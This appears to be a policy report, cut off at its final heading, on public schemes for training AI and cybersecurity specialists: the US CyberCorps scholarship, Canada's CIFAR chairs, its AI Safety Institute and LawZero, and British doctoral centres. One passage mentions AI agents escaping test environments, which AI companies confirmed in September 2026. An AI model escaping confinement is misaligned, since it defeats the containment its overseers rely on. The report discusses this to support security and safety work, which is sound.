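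Unlike AI companies, most American power companies in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so an accident at one brought no customers to another. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon. If new rules after an accident cost a rival $200 million but it gains customers worth $300 million, the accident leaves it better off. AI companies probably share an interest in preventing a disaster large enough to turn governments against the whole industry. They have much less reason to help one another avoid the smaller failures that are the usual warning of a disaster. Nuclear companies now routinely report such failures to each other.

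Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are nevertheless planning a body that resembles INPO more than SRC. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch this standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. 李 gives the most detailed description in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, listing rules for reporting accidents, support for independent tests before a model's release, and a system for certifying auditors.

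Certifying auditors could lead to more training. Stockbrokers must pass their regulator's examinations, and trainees in effect pay for their own preparation by accepting low wages. A recognised qualification in testing AI models might similarly persuade people to pay for a course, or employers to offer one. But the courses would need teachers, and the new body would need experts of its own. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed the body, wants the industry to give it enough money to attract "world-class technical talent". Unless the body also trains people, it will hire them from the companies and institutes that already do this work.

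Competitors object that the largest companies would write rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law, according to Fladgate. A shared fund for students, open to any company that pays, would be easier to defend than shared rules about which models may be released.

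The nuclear companies also had a regulator that could shut their plants, and they built their academy while that regulator was threatening to write the rules itself. American AI companies face no comparable threat. 李 reports that the White House has told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government gets further involved. They may well agree, but Philadelphia Electric belonged to INPO and still changed its management only after the NRC closed its plant.

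## The American cybersecurity scholarship repaid in government service

Since 2001 the American government has paid for students to learn cybersecurity on condition that they then work for the government. The programme, CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, grew out of a 1998 presidential directive on protecting the country's computer systems, and its first intake was 31 students. The NSF funds it alongside graduate fellowships that leave people free to work anywhere. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps track of the scholars.

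### From selection to service

Universities compete for NSF grants, and a professor at each winning university chooses the students. Applicants must study full-time and be American citizens or permanent residents. Permanent residents take a risk, because most agencies hire only citizens, according to *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

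The scholarship covers tuition and fees for up to three years and includes a stipend. The current rules, in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, set the stipend at $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. Each scholar also gets $6,000 a year for expenses such as books, conferences and a laptop.

Scholars take paid government internships in the summer. An agency can see how good an intern is before offering her a permanent job, and it can start her security clearance early. Scholars have to find their own internships and jobs, but agencies can hire them without the usual open competition.

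Graduates must work in a qualifying job for as long as their scholarship lasted, and for at least one year. They have 18 months to start and five years to complete their service. By law, at least 70 per cent of scholars should go to federal executive agencies. Up to 20 per cent can work for Congress or for state, local and tribal governments, and up to 10 per cent can teach cybersecurity at participating universities. A job with an ordinary government contractor does not count.

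A graduate who doesn't serve has to repay the scholarship. If she doesn't pay at once, the debt becomes a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. If she serves for part of the time, she owes proportionately less. Under the NSF's rule (2023), scholars can ask the agency to postpone their service or cancel their debt. The NSF can postpone service for further study or family leave, but it cancels debts only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. Between 2014 and 2023 it released just 12 students from their obligations.

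### One student's choice

For a student taking a two-year master's degree with tuition of $20,000 a year, the scholarship comes to $126,000, including her stipend and allowance. In NSF's *2023 Biennial Report* (2024), scholars who had graduated with a master's degree since 2018 earned about $83,000 on average. A private security firm might offer her $120,000, or a frontier AI company might offer her $400,000.

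| Two years' pay minus any debt, dollars | Private job pays 120,000 | Private job pays 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves both years | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| Serves one year, then leaves | 140,000 | 420,000 |
| Leaves at once | 114,000 | 674,000 |

The table leaves out tax and interest. Each year of service cancels $63,000 of debt, which is like adding that amount to her government salary. She is therefore better off financially in government service if the private job pays less than $146,000. This gives her a reason to turn down the security firm for two years, even though it pays nearly 50% more. After that she has no debt left to cancel, and staying in government costs her $37,000 a year.

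The same obligation would not keep her from the AI company. She would be half a million dollars better off over two years if she left immediately, and the company could easily pay off the loan for her. The government would get its money back but would have to find someone else to do the job. The CyberCorps debt is based on the cost of the training rather than the employer's loss, as Moen and Rosen's quitting fee is, so it is too small when the government badly needs the person.

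Scholars have reasons besides money to honor their service commitment. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, one said they felt guilty about taking a private job after promising to work for the government and worried that it would reflect badly on the university.

### Where scholars went to work

By January 2022 the programme had awarded 4,707 scholarships at a cost of about $621 million, or $132,000 each. GAO reports that 3,430 of the recipients, 73 per cent, had started qualifying jobs. The NSF's later report gives a placement rate of 94 per cent as of October 2023, but that rate covers only graduates. GAO's percentage also includes people who were still studying, and around 1,000 students are enrolled in a typical year.

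Of the graduates who started their first job between 2012 and 2023, 83 per cent did so within six months of graduating, and 3 per cent took longer than the 18 months allowed.

| First employer, 2001 to October 2021 | Scholars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal executive agencies | 2,191 | 64% |
| National laboratories and federally funded research centres | 810 | 24% |
| Congress, state, local and tribal governments | 286 | 8% |
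| Others | 139 | 4% |

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, hired the most scholars, 678. The research centres include MITRE, a non-profit corporation that works for the government, which took 285. GAO was unsure whether the law allowed scholars to serve at such centres and was still looking into the question in 2022.

These figures show that the obligation gets people into government, but how long they stay is much less clear. OPM surveys graduates for up to eight years after their service ends, but between 2014 and 2019 only 32 to 50 per cent replied. GAO judged the results too incomplete to show whether the programme was retaining people. OPM also checked scholars' employment only at the start and end of their service, although the law requires a check every year.

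The NSF has since published some results from the 2023 survey. Among graduates who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier, 31 per cent were still in their first position. About 60 per cent had left it within three years, which is also the longest anyone has to serve. That figure includes people who moved between agencies, for example from the Navy to the Department of Energy, as well as those who left government. Young professionals also change jobs often in any case. The survey may be biased in either direction, because people who have left government have less reason to answer, while those who stay in intelligence agencies are hard to track.

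It is just as uncertain how many recipients would have made the same choices without the scholarship. Some told CyberScoop that they had always wanted to work in government, and others that they had never considered it and needed a way to pay for their education. The service obligation changes where the second group works, but many in both groups would probably have studied cybersecurity anyway. The programme has therefore probably moved more people into government than it has added to the profession.

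Plenty of beginners seem willing to work for the government without a scholarship. In July 2026 the Defense Department announced a 12-month cyber apprenticeship that requires no degree. IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance* gives the pay as $22,584 a year, far below what private firms pay interns. Even so, more than 15,000 people applied, and the department closed applications early (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many applicants may be unsuitable, and an apprentice cannot replace someone with a master's degree. But a lack of willing beginners is evidently not the whole reason the department was short of over 20,000 cybersecurity staff in 2025.

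### What the programme's directors say

For *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University interviewed the professors who run CyberCorps at their universities. They complained most about what happens after graduation. Scholars wait a long time for security clearances and often don't know whether they will get a job, while private firms can hire them straight away. Professors told GAO that a top-secret clearance can take up to two years, longer than the 18 months a graduate has to find a post. Some hiring managers had never heard of the programme.

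CSET recommends that agencies begin the security clearance process before scholars graduate and give them more preference in hiring. Both changes would make the service obligation easier to meet without increasing the scholarship.

The directors also wanted money for more doctoral students. CSET is cautious about this, since people with doctorates make up less than 2 per cent of the federal cybersecurity workforce and nobody knows how many more the agencies would hire. Doctoral graduates were 5.4 per cent of those who finished CyberCorps in 2022 and 2023, already a larger share than in the federal workforce. A country that wanted researchers would also count jobs outside government, because many of the people who can supervise research are employed there.

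Some directors thought the NSF gave too much weight to research when it judged their programmes. A college can be good at training people to defend networks without publishing much. These directors also found it frustrating to reapply from scratch when their existing programmes met every requirement, and they wanted the NSF to take rising tuition and living costs into account.

### When the government stopped hiring

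The scholarship depends on the government having jobs to offer. In early 2025 the Trump administration began shrinking the federal workforce, and from February agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled job offers to scholars. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* describes emails in which the programme's administrators told scholars to "get creative" when looking for work and reminded them that contractor jobs didn't count. The administrators also cancelled the January career fair where scholars usually met employers.

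As the 18-month deadline approached, some 250 scholars organised to ask for relief. One, a student at Indiana University who already owed over $100,000 from her first degree, faced another $150,000 in debt. Scholars could postpone the debt by studying for another degree or meet the obligation through military service, but they had signed up for neither. State and local governments also had few openings. The White House proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65 per cent for 2026.

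Under the private repayment contracts that economists usually discuss, a worker pays if she decides to leave, but a CyberCorps scholar could have to repay her scholarship because an agency withdrew its job offer. The NSF funds the scholarships and the agencies do the hiring, so an agency that withdraws an offer saves a salary and bears none of the resulting debt.

That risk makes the scholarship worth less to new applicants. If a student would owe $126,000 if no agency hired her, and she thinks the chance of that is 5%, her expected debt is $6,300. At 50%, it is $63,000, half the value of the scholarship. Students who can't afford a degree without the scholarship are also the least able to take that risk. A former White House official told Route Fifty that professors might become reluctant to nominate anyone.

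Scholars suggested that the government cancel the debts of people who had tried and failed to find a government post. This would be hard to administer, because someone who preferred a private job could apply to agencies half-heartedly and then claim to have failed. They also suggested offering a scholarship only when a job was waiting at the end. That would remove the risk, but agencies would have to commit to hiring people two or three years ahead, through changes of budget and president.

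In November 2025 OPM promised a "mass deferment", which would give graduates more time once that autumn's government shutdown had ended. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported that OPM gave no timetable. No scholar had yet gone into repayment, according to MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown*. A deferment would help only if agencies started hiring again before it ran out.

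The following month the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, offered 100 internships to scholars. Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* explains that CISA might offer permanent jobs to some of the interns. But in spring 2026 CISA withdrew its plan for summer interns during another funding shutdown, this time at its parent department. It could have reversed that decision when the shutdown ended, but by then scholars had seen offers made and withdrawn for more than a year.

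### From CyberCorps to CyberAICorps

In February 2026 the NSF renamed the programme CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service and widened its scope. "CyberAI" means both using AI in cybersecurity and protecting AI systems. NSF's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* traces the change to an earlier study of whether the CyberCorps model would work for AI.

A university now applies in one of two areas. In the cyber area, scholars take at least four courses in cybersecurity and two in AI, and they learn to use AI to defend networks. In the AI area, they take at least four courses in AI and two in cybersecurity, and they learn to protect AI models, the data that goes into them and the systems that run them. NSF's *FAQ* says that AI material within existing cybersecurity courses can count towards the two AI courses. A university with a strong security department can therefore qualify for the cyber area without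 teaching a separate course on machine learning.

In a spring 2026 email, OPM and the NSF extended the change to the old programme, telling universities not to admit anyone without a plan for acquiring AI skills. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* quotes their warning that students "will not be employable" in two or three years without a substantial background in AI. In the same email, they suspended the target of placing 70 per cent of scholars in federal agencies because it was out of reach for now.

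Existing scholars were unimpressed. One told CyberScoop that the administrators were treating them as "legacy" students to be shut in a closet and forgotten, and that almost all of their universities had been discouraging the use of AI. Their complaint was reasonable, since they had followed the rules of a programme whose managers now said those rules would leave graduates unemployable, and many still had no job. The email did give them some practical help by easing the requirements for internships and placement.

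There is a good case for the change itself, because AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses in software, and a graduate who has never worked with one will be at a disadvantage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the new training in *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key* (2026), but also wants a central website for government jobs in AI and cybersecurity, faster hiring, and shared teaching materials for smaller colleges. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the programme is offering AI training to the universities already in it, which can also spend some of their grant on developing their own.

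On 28 July 2026 the NSF announced grants to the first 14 universities, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. A second round of proposals had closed a week earlier, for grants in the financial year that began in October. The NSF expects to support up to 25 projects a year, including smaller grants for developing courses, which don't fund scholarships and can cover AI alone.

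### How much of it is AI safety research?

Protecting an AI system from attackers is different from making sure it behaves as intended when nobody is attacking it. A security specialist might stop a foreign government from stealing a model or poisoning its training data. An alignment researcher might study whether the model misleads its users, which even a perfectly secure model can do.

Cybersecurity and AI safety overlap. The NSF's rules mention adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model go wrong, and many safety researchers work on the same problem. People who understand hacking are also well placed to test how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. The escapes from test environments that AI companies confirmed in September 2026 showed that keeping an AI agent confined is a job for security engineers as well as safety researchers.

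But most of the first projects seem to be about cybersecurity with AI tools. NSF lists their titles, which fall roughly into three groups.

| Emphasis of the project's title | Universities |
|---|---|
| Using AI, mostly for cybersecurity | Arizona State; California State, San Bernardino; New Haven; New Jersey Institute of Technology; Texas A&M; Texas at Dallas; Texas at El Paso |
| Making AI systems secure | Central Florida; Vanderbilt |
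| Both, or unclear | Augusta; Michigan Technological; Old Dominion; Rhode Island; West Florida |

Vanderbilt's "Secure and Trustworthy AI Research and Training Program" is the closest to safety research. Arizona State's "AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Scholars Program" is more typical. Titles are weak evidence of what a university will teach, and every project must include some of both subjects. But the curriculum's history also suggests that most projects are closer to cybersecurity than to safety research. According to a presentation from NIST (2026), the government's standards institute, the NSF and its partners began outlining AI content for existing cybersecurity degrees in February 2024. They had six months to finish, and according to the presentation, AI was changing faster than they could write.

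One of the 14 grants will give the University of West Florida $1.74 million to support 16 scholars, or about $109,000 each, according to Business News This Week's *UWF Center for Cybersecurity and AI Receives Dollar 1.74M NSF Award*. If the other 13 grants match it, the first round will train 224 people for about $24 million. Only 32 would be at the two universities whose grant titles emphasise securing AI. If the mix of degrees stays as it was in 2022 and 2023, about 12 of the 224 would be doctoral students. Probably even fewer will go on to do AI safety research.

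Those few would also need an eligible employer. Testing AI models for a federal agency meets the obligation, but doing the same work at Anthropic or an independent non-profit institute does not. A scholarship meant to produce safety researchers could accept such institutes as employers, much as CyberCorps has accepted MITRE. Graduates would then have more posts to choose from, and a federal hiring freeze would affect them less. To compete with a company offering $400,000, the scholarship would still need better-paid posts or a penalty larger than the cost of a degree.

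## Canada's public investment in AI researchers and where they went to work

Canada paid for research on neural networks for decades before the technology was worth much. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and today's frontier AI models are all neural networks. Unlike the American cybersecurity scholarship, Canada's research grants didn't restrict where people could work afterwards, and several of the best-known researchers trained with this money joined foreign companies.

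### Research that few others would fund

CIFAR, originally the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a non-profit organisation that gets about 70 per cent of its income from governments. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department that funds it. In an evaluation of CIFAR, ISED (2022) dates the organisation's first AI programme to 1983.

In 1987, when most computer scientists expected little from neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton moved from the United States to the University of Toronto with CIFAR's support. In 2004 he started a CIFAR programme on neural networks, which Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York University joined. The three later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. CIFAR mainly paid for researchers to meet and work together, while Canada's research councils covered most of the salaries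 and equipment.

CIFAR's share of the cost was small. ISED gave it C$154 million between 1987 and 2021, or about C$4.5 million a year, for subjects ranging from quantum materials to child development. Neural networks got only part of that. Hardly anyone else was paying for neural network research, so an unusually large share of the work funded by the early grants probably would not have happened without them.

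In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their start-up the following year and hired all three. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* treats that sale as the start of a broader move of AI research from universities to large technology firms. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI, where he later co-led a safety team. David Silver, who wrote his doctorate at the University of Alberta, led the DeepMind project that beat the world's best Go players. These people are famous because of what they did at foreign companies, so their careers are weak evidence of where a typical Canadian graduate went.

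### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

In 2017 Canada became the first country to announce a national AI strategy. The government gave CIFAR C$125 million, of which C$86.5 million was for research chairs, which are five-year awards that help universities recruit or keep professors. CIFAR approves professors nominated by three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Mila in Montreal, which Bengio founded.

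Chair funding pays for both training and retention. ISED found that between January 2019 and March 2021, one institute's chairs spent about 42 per cent of their money on graduate students' pay and training, and 40 per cent on topping up the professors' own salaries.

The government renewed the strategy in 2021 with C$443.8 million over ten years, most of it for purposes other than training researchers.

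| Second phase of the strategy | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Research chairs and other academic talent, through CIFAR | 162.2 |
| Commercial AI projects, through industry clusters | 125.0 |
| The three institutes' work with companies | 60.0 |
| CIFAR's research programmes in all subjects | 48.0 |
| Computing for researchers | 40.0 |
| Technical standards | 8.6 |
| Total | 443.8 |

By May 2026 CIFAR had allocated all of its C$162.2 million. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the last C$24 million went to 42 professors at nine universities, bringing the number of chairs to 143. Each of the 42 will get about C$114,000 a year. If they spend it as the chairs at that one institute did, about C$48,000 of that will go to students, enough to support one or two.

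In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked for another C$186 million to extend the programme to 2036, warning that Canada would otherwise have "no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment". The government decided to write a broader strategy first. ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* presents the result, *AI for All*, as a plan for turning the country's research strength into benefits for Canadians. This framing emphasizes using AI more than training people to study it.

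### What the government's evaluations found

The programme grew. ISED counted 105 chairs in March 2021, of whom the programme had recruited 55 and retained 50. Members of the three institutes supervised 504 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2017/18 and 1,431 in 2020/21. Some of that increase may not be new training, because professors who joined an institute could bring students they were already supervising.

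ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) reports that 310 students of the chairs graduated in 2023/24, almost twice the target for 2026. Dividing a tenth of the C$162.2 million by 310 gives about C$52,000 per graduate. The full public cost was higher, because 84 per cent of chairs in the earlier survey also had money from the research councils.

It is harder to tell how many professors would have left without the money. Both evaluations asked chairs which other posts they had considered.

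| Posts considered besides the chair | 2022 evaluation | 2025 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad only | 42% | 40% |
| Both abroad and in Canada | 33% | 21% |
| In Canada only | 10% | 10% |
| None | 15% | 19% |
| Chairs who answered | 52 | 72 |

Most chairs had therefore thought about working abroad, which suggests that the programme competed for people who could have gone elsewhere. But they may not have had job offers there. ISED also asked only people who had accepted a chair, so its sample excluded anyone who had turned one down to join Google.

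In the 2025 survey, 42 per cent of chairs also said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Researchers have an obvious interest in saying this, though somewhat reassuringly, more than half did not. Most of the others said the work would have been smaller, slower or worse.

The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that Canada had 10 per cent of the world's top 0.5 per cent of AI researchers in 2019, ranking second, and 3 per cent in 2022, ranking sixth. According to ISED, Canada kept adding researchers but other countries added them faster. The group is also so small that a country's share can change a lot when a few people move. Still, a programme meant to keep Canada near the top did not prevent the fall, though nobody knows how much further Canada would have fallen without it.

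### Where the graduates went

Neither evaluation reports how many graduates stayed in Canada. ISED wanted to survey trainees in 2022, but CIFAR had contact details only for a small group of early-career scholars, most of them outside Canada. For the 2025 evaluation, ISED surveyed professors and companies but not students.

The best-known Canadian evidence covers technical graduates in general. In 2018 Zachary Spicer and colleagues used LinkedIn to find out where people who had graduated in science, engineering or mathematics from the universities of Toronto, Waterloo and British Columbia in 2015 and 2016 were working. About a quarter were working outside Canada, as were about two thirds of the software engineers. These shares may be too high, because people with international careers may be more likely to keep a LinkedIn profile. The study also covered only three leading universities, and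 it looked at graduates soon after they finished, when some would later return and others had yet to leave. It doesn't show where people with AI doctorates went, but its results make it plausible that many left Canada.

Canada may also have lacked employers for these researchers. Only 4.7 per cent of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, according to ISED, and Canadian AI companies often sell their intellectual property or move abroad. When a country trains specialists but lacks firms that need them, many are likely to leave. However, 34 per cent of companies surveyed about their work with the institutes named a shortage of skilled staff as one of their biggest challenges.

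### When a company hires the teacher

A professor who joins a company takes her skills with her and stops training most of the students she would have taught. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of the University of Rochester studied the loss of training. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, summarises their early results. They counted 221 AI professors at North American universities who took jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018, then looked at AI start-ups founded by graduates of the universities those professors left.

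After the departures, start-ups founded by these graduates raised less early funding. The effect was strongest for the ten leading universities, for founders with doctorates and for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. This is roughly what one would expect if students had learned less from the professors who remained.

Companies don't choose professors at random, however. They may hire from universities where something else is changing, for example where local start-ups are losing investors. Gofman and Jin tested for such shocks in the version they later published and thought them an unlikely explanation. A more basic limit is that start-up funding measures only one use of a student's training. It leaves out graduates who joined large companies or became researchers, and whatever the departing professors achieved at Google. Gofman and Jin wanted further work on both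 groups before anyone judged the net effect.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) tracked researchers more broadly, using the affiliations listed on their publications. For example, someone who publishes from the University of Toronto for several years and then from Google counts as having moved to industry. The study found a growing net flow from universities to companies, particularly from elite universities to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Deep learning researchers and more highly cited researchers were more likely to move.

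They also compared changes in citations for researchers who moved and similar researchers who stayed. Movers' influence rose at first, then declined the longer they spent in industry. In a follow-up with newer data, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. They also found that the movers' research then tended to become less novel and less influential.

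This doesn't mean they became worse researchers. A company may keep its best results secret, so a scientist's published work can get worse while her actual work improves. Publication records also don't show the move of anyone who stops publishing after joining a company, or of a student who goes straight into industry without having written a paper, so more researchers probably moved to companies than the records show. Secrecy is still a loss for public funders, because other researchers can build only on what companies publish.

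These studies cover moves between sectors, and a researcher can go from a university to a company without leaving Canada. Google employed Hinton in Toronto, and he kept a post at the university. He taught less, but he still lived and paid taxes in Canada.

### Did taxpayers get their money back?

One reading of this history is that Canadian taxpayers trained staff for foreign companies. This is the poaching externality, but between countries instead of firms. Canada's government recovers the cost of training mainly through tax, which it collects only from people who stay. Suppose training a student costs the public C$60,000 and raises her later tax payments by C$15,000 a year. If she stays in Canada, she repays the cost in four years. If half of her class leaves right after training, the other half must work for eight years to repay the cost of training the whole class.

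Supporters of the strategy reply that the people who stayed attracted others. Canada kept Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, in Alberta, where they could train students. Several people told ISED that expatriates were coming home. Foreign companies opened laboratories near the institutes for access to the professors and their students. Accenture's *Key Impacts of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* lists Microsoft and Google DeepMind among the investors in Canadian laboratories. CIFAR (2024) counts more than 30 announcements of foreign investment in AI and technology since 2018, worth an estimated 33.6 billion US dollars.

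That figure is nearly 270 times the C$125 million of the first phase, even before converting the currency, but it isn't a return on the strategy. Announced investments don't always happen, many of them would have come anyway, and most of the profits go to the foreign owners. DeepMind shut its Edmonton laboratory in 2023, but the three professors who had led it, including Sutton, were still in Alberta when their CIFAR chairs were renewed in May 2026. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the chairs keep people. The closure is also a reason not to count laboratories as a lasting benefit.

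Canadians also benefit from the research itself, since anyone can use a published method. But they would have got much of that benefit if another country had paid, so it is a weak reason for Canada to pay when others are willing to. In the 1990s, few others were willing to pay. The early grants cost so little, and neural networks turned out to be so useful, that the grants were almost certainly worthwhile even if every student had emigrated. It is much less clear that the spending since 2017 has been worthwhile for Canadians, because by then governments and companies around the world were spending heavily on AI.

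Whether researchers stay in Canada matters less for AI safety. A Toronto graduate who makes models safer at Anthropic in San Francisco pays no Canadian tax but still protects Canadians. Canada loses that protection if she stays in Toronto but works on something else. The chairs don't prevent this, because professors who hold them can choose their subjects and also work in industry. According to Hemmadi, the chairs renewed in May 2026 included those of David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety, and Jeff Clune, who recently co-founded a start-up trying to build AI that improves itself.

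### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and gave CIFAR C$27 million to run a research programme for it. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that its directors wanted to build a community of specialists and would focus first on known and emerging risks rather than the danger that AI might threaten humanity's survival. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a public register of federal spending, lists developing and retaining "highly-qualified personnel" among the expected results.

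CIFAR has mostly funded short projects led by people who already have academic posts.

| Awards | Projects | C$ for each | C$ in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Solution Networks | 2 | 700,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Alignment projects, February 2026 | 4 | 165,000 | 660,000 |
| Second Catalyst awards, March 2026 | 8 | over 125,000 on average | over 1,000,000 |

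The first ten grants have the clearest training component. Each supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, or 20 people at most across all ten (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A postdoctoral researcher has a doctorate but is still learning to lead research, and someone from another branch of machine learning could use the year to move into safety. However, a C$100,000 grant will hardly pay two people for a full year, and a project that short may employ someone the professor had already trained.

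Some of the work is clearly AI safety research. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes a project in which Bengio will look for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, and others on aligning AI with human values and stopping models from memorising private data. But one of the first ten projects is developing a tool to detect foreign interference. The Solution Networks are further from AI safety research. According to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*, they work on reducing dialect bias and protecting courts from synthetic content. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, reports that the eight projects announced in March 2026 approach safety through the social sciences and humanities.

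The four alignment projects are closer to the technical core of AI safety and draw on game theory, statistics and physics. CIFAR funds them as its part of the Alignment Project, an international coalition led by the British government's AI Security Institute (CIFAR, 2026). Each project lasts a year, with a possible second, and comes with computing power and expert help. Although the funding isn't called a training grant, it will train people if physicists and statisticians use it to learn the field.

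The 24 projects together cost a little over C$4 million, about 15 per cent of the C$27 million. The ten first grants and the four alignment projects account for less than C$1.7 million. Even if all of that were spent on technical safety research, it would be roughly a tenth of the strategy's annual funding for academic talent.

### LawZero

On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum for a single organisation, LawZero, a non-profit research laboratory that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that would give honest, evidence-based answers without pursuing its own goals and could monitor AI agents built by others. LawZero (2026) gives the funding as "up to" C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports C$150 million from Canada and €100 million, or more than C$160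 million, from Germany. These amounts add up to slightly more than the announced maximum, so the final amount is uncertain.

Canada's share is more than five times the budget of CIFAR's safety research programme, and almost as much as the C$162.2 million for academic talent over ten years. LawZero plans to spend the money on more researchers, a computing centre in Canada and an office in Berlin. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, mentions no courses or fellowships among the plans. It reports that LawZero grew out of Mila and that many of LawZero's researchers have connections there. Mila has already done much of the training, partly at public expense, and LawZero will mostly employ people who are already trained.

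If LawZero spent half of the C$300 million on computing and the rest on researchers who each cost C$300,000 a year, it could employ 100 people for five years. If a fifth of them came straight from university, 20 people would learn to do safety research there, working beside experienced researchers every day. The first Catalyst Grants could support about the same number of people, but for a fifth as long.

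LawZero could do more for Canada by giving graduates a reason to stay. Mila doctoral graduates who wanted to work on the safety of large models used to find most of the well-paid jobs in San Francisco or London. A big laboratory in Montreal changes that, although its pay will have to compete with that of frontier AI companies. LawZero will also recruit from the small group of people who can supervise students. If it hires Mila's professors full-time, Gofman and Jin's results suggest that the next group of students will suffer. It could avoid much of that harm by letting its researchers keep university posts and supervise doctoral students, as CIFAR's chairs with jobs in industry already can.

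## British public money for AI safety research and doctoral training

The British government supports AI safety mainly through two bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, pays universities to train doctoral students, some of whom study AI safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests frontier models, employs safety researchers and funds others around the world. Neither requires the people it trains to work for the government afterwards, as American cybersecurity scholars must, so they can work anywhere.

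### How a Centre for Doctoral Training works

UKRI funds Centres for Doctoral Training, in which one or more universities admit several yearly intakes of students to work on a single theme. British doctoral students have traditionally learned research from one supervisor, but students who start at a centre in the same year take courses together and share laboratory space. Each student still writes a separate thesis. The public grant covers their fees and a tax-free stipend. Partner companies and public bodies suggest problems, host interns and sometimes pay for a student.

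A centre can offer courses that would be too expensive to run for one student. Its students also depend less on a single professor, which helps if that professor leaves for a technology company. The partners get to know students before they graduate, much as members of the American chip makers' consortium do.

UKRI funded a centre in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI) at King's College London and Imperial College London as part of a £100 million investment in AI training. King's planned five yearly intakes from September 2019, with around 65 students in all (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). The announcement doesn't give the centre's share of the £100 million.

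STAI CDT's *PhD programme* describes four years of research alongside courses in technical methods, ethics and communicating with the public. Students also do a group project with the industrial partners, who helped design the curriculum. Companies have committed over £1 million, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*.

STAI CDT's *Apply Now* invited applications for at least four "aligned" places, whose holders join the centre's activities but get their funding elsewhere. These places are a cheap way to train more people, because adding a student to an existing course costs little. They also make the centre's effect harder to measure, because many aligned students would presumably have done a doctorate anyway.

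Nobody seems to have published figures on where the graduates work, only individual accounts. Richard Willis, for example, took a postdoctoral post on a project funded by AISI, according to STAI CDT (2025), so one part of the government paid for his training and another for the job that kept him in the field. But he is one of about 65 students, and the last intake isn't due to finish until 2027.

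In 2023 King's College London bid for a successor centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI. UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023) lists the bid among those that passed the first stage. King's now runs its own doctoral programme under that name, which suggests that the bid later failed.

The University of York won a centre for doctoral training in a £117 million funding round. The centre will take 12 students a year for five years, according to the university's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training*. Their subjects range from computer science to law and sociology, so only some will do technical research. The centre will focus on how to show that an autonomous system is safe and stays safe as the system and its surroundings change.

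### How close is this to work on frontier models?

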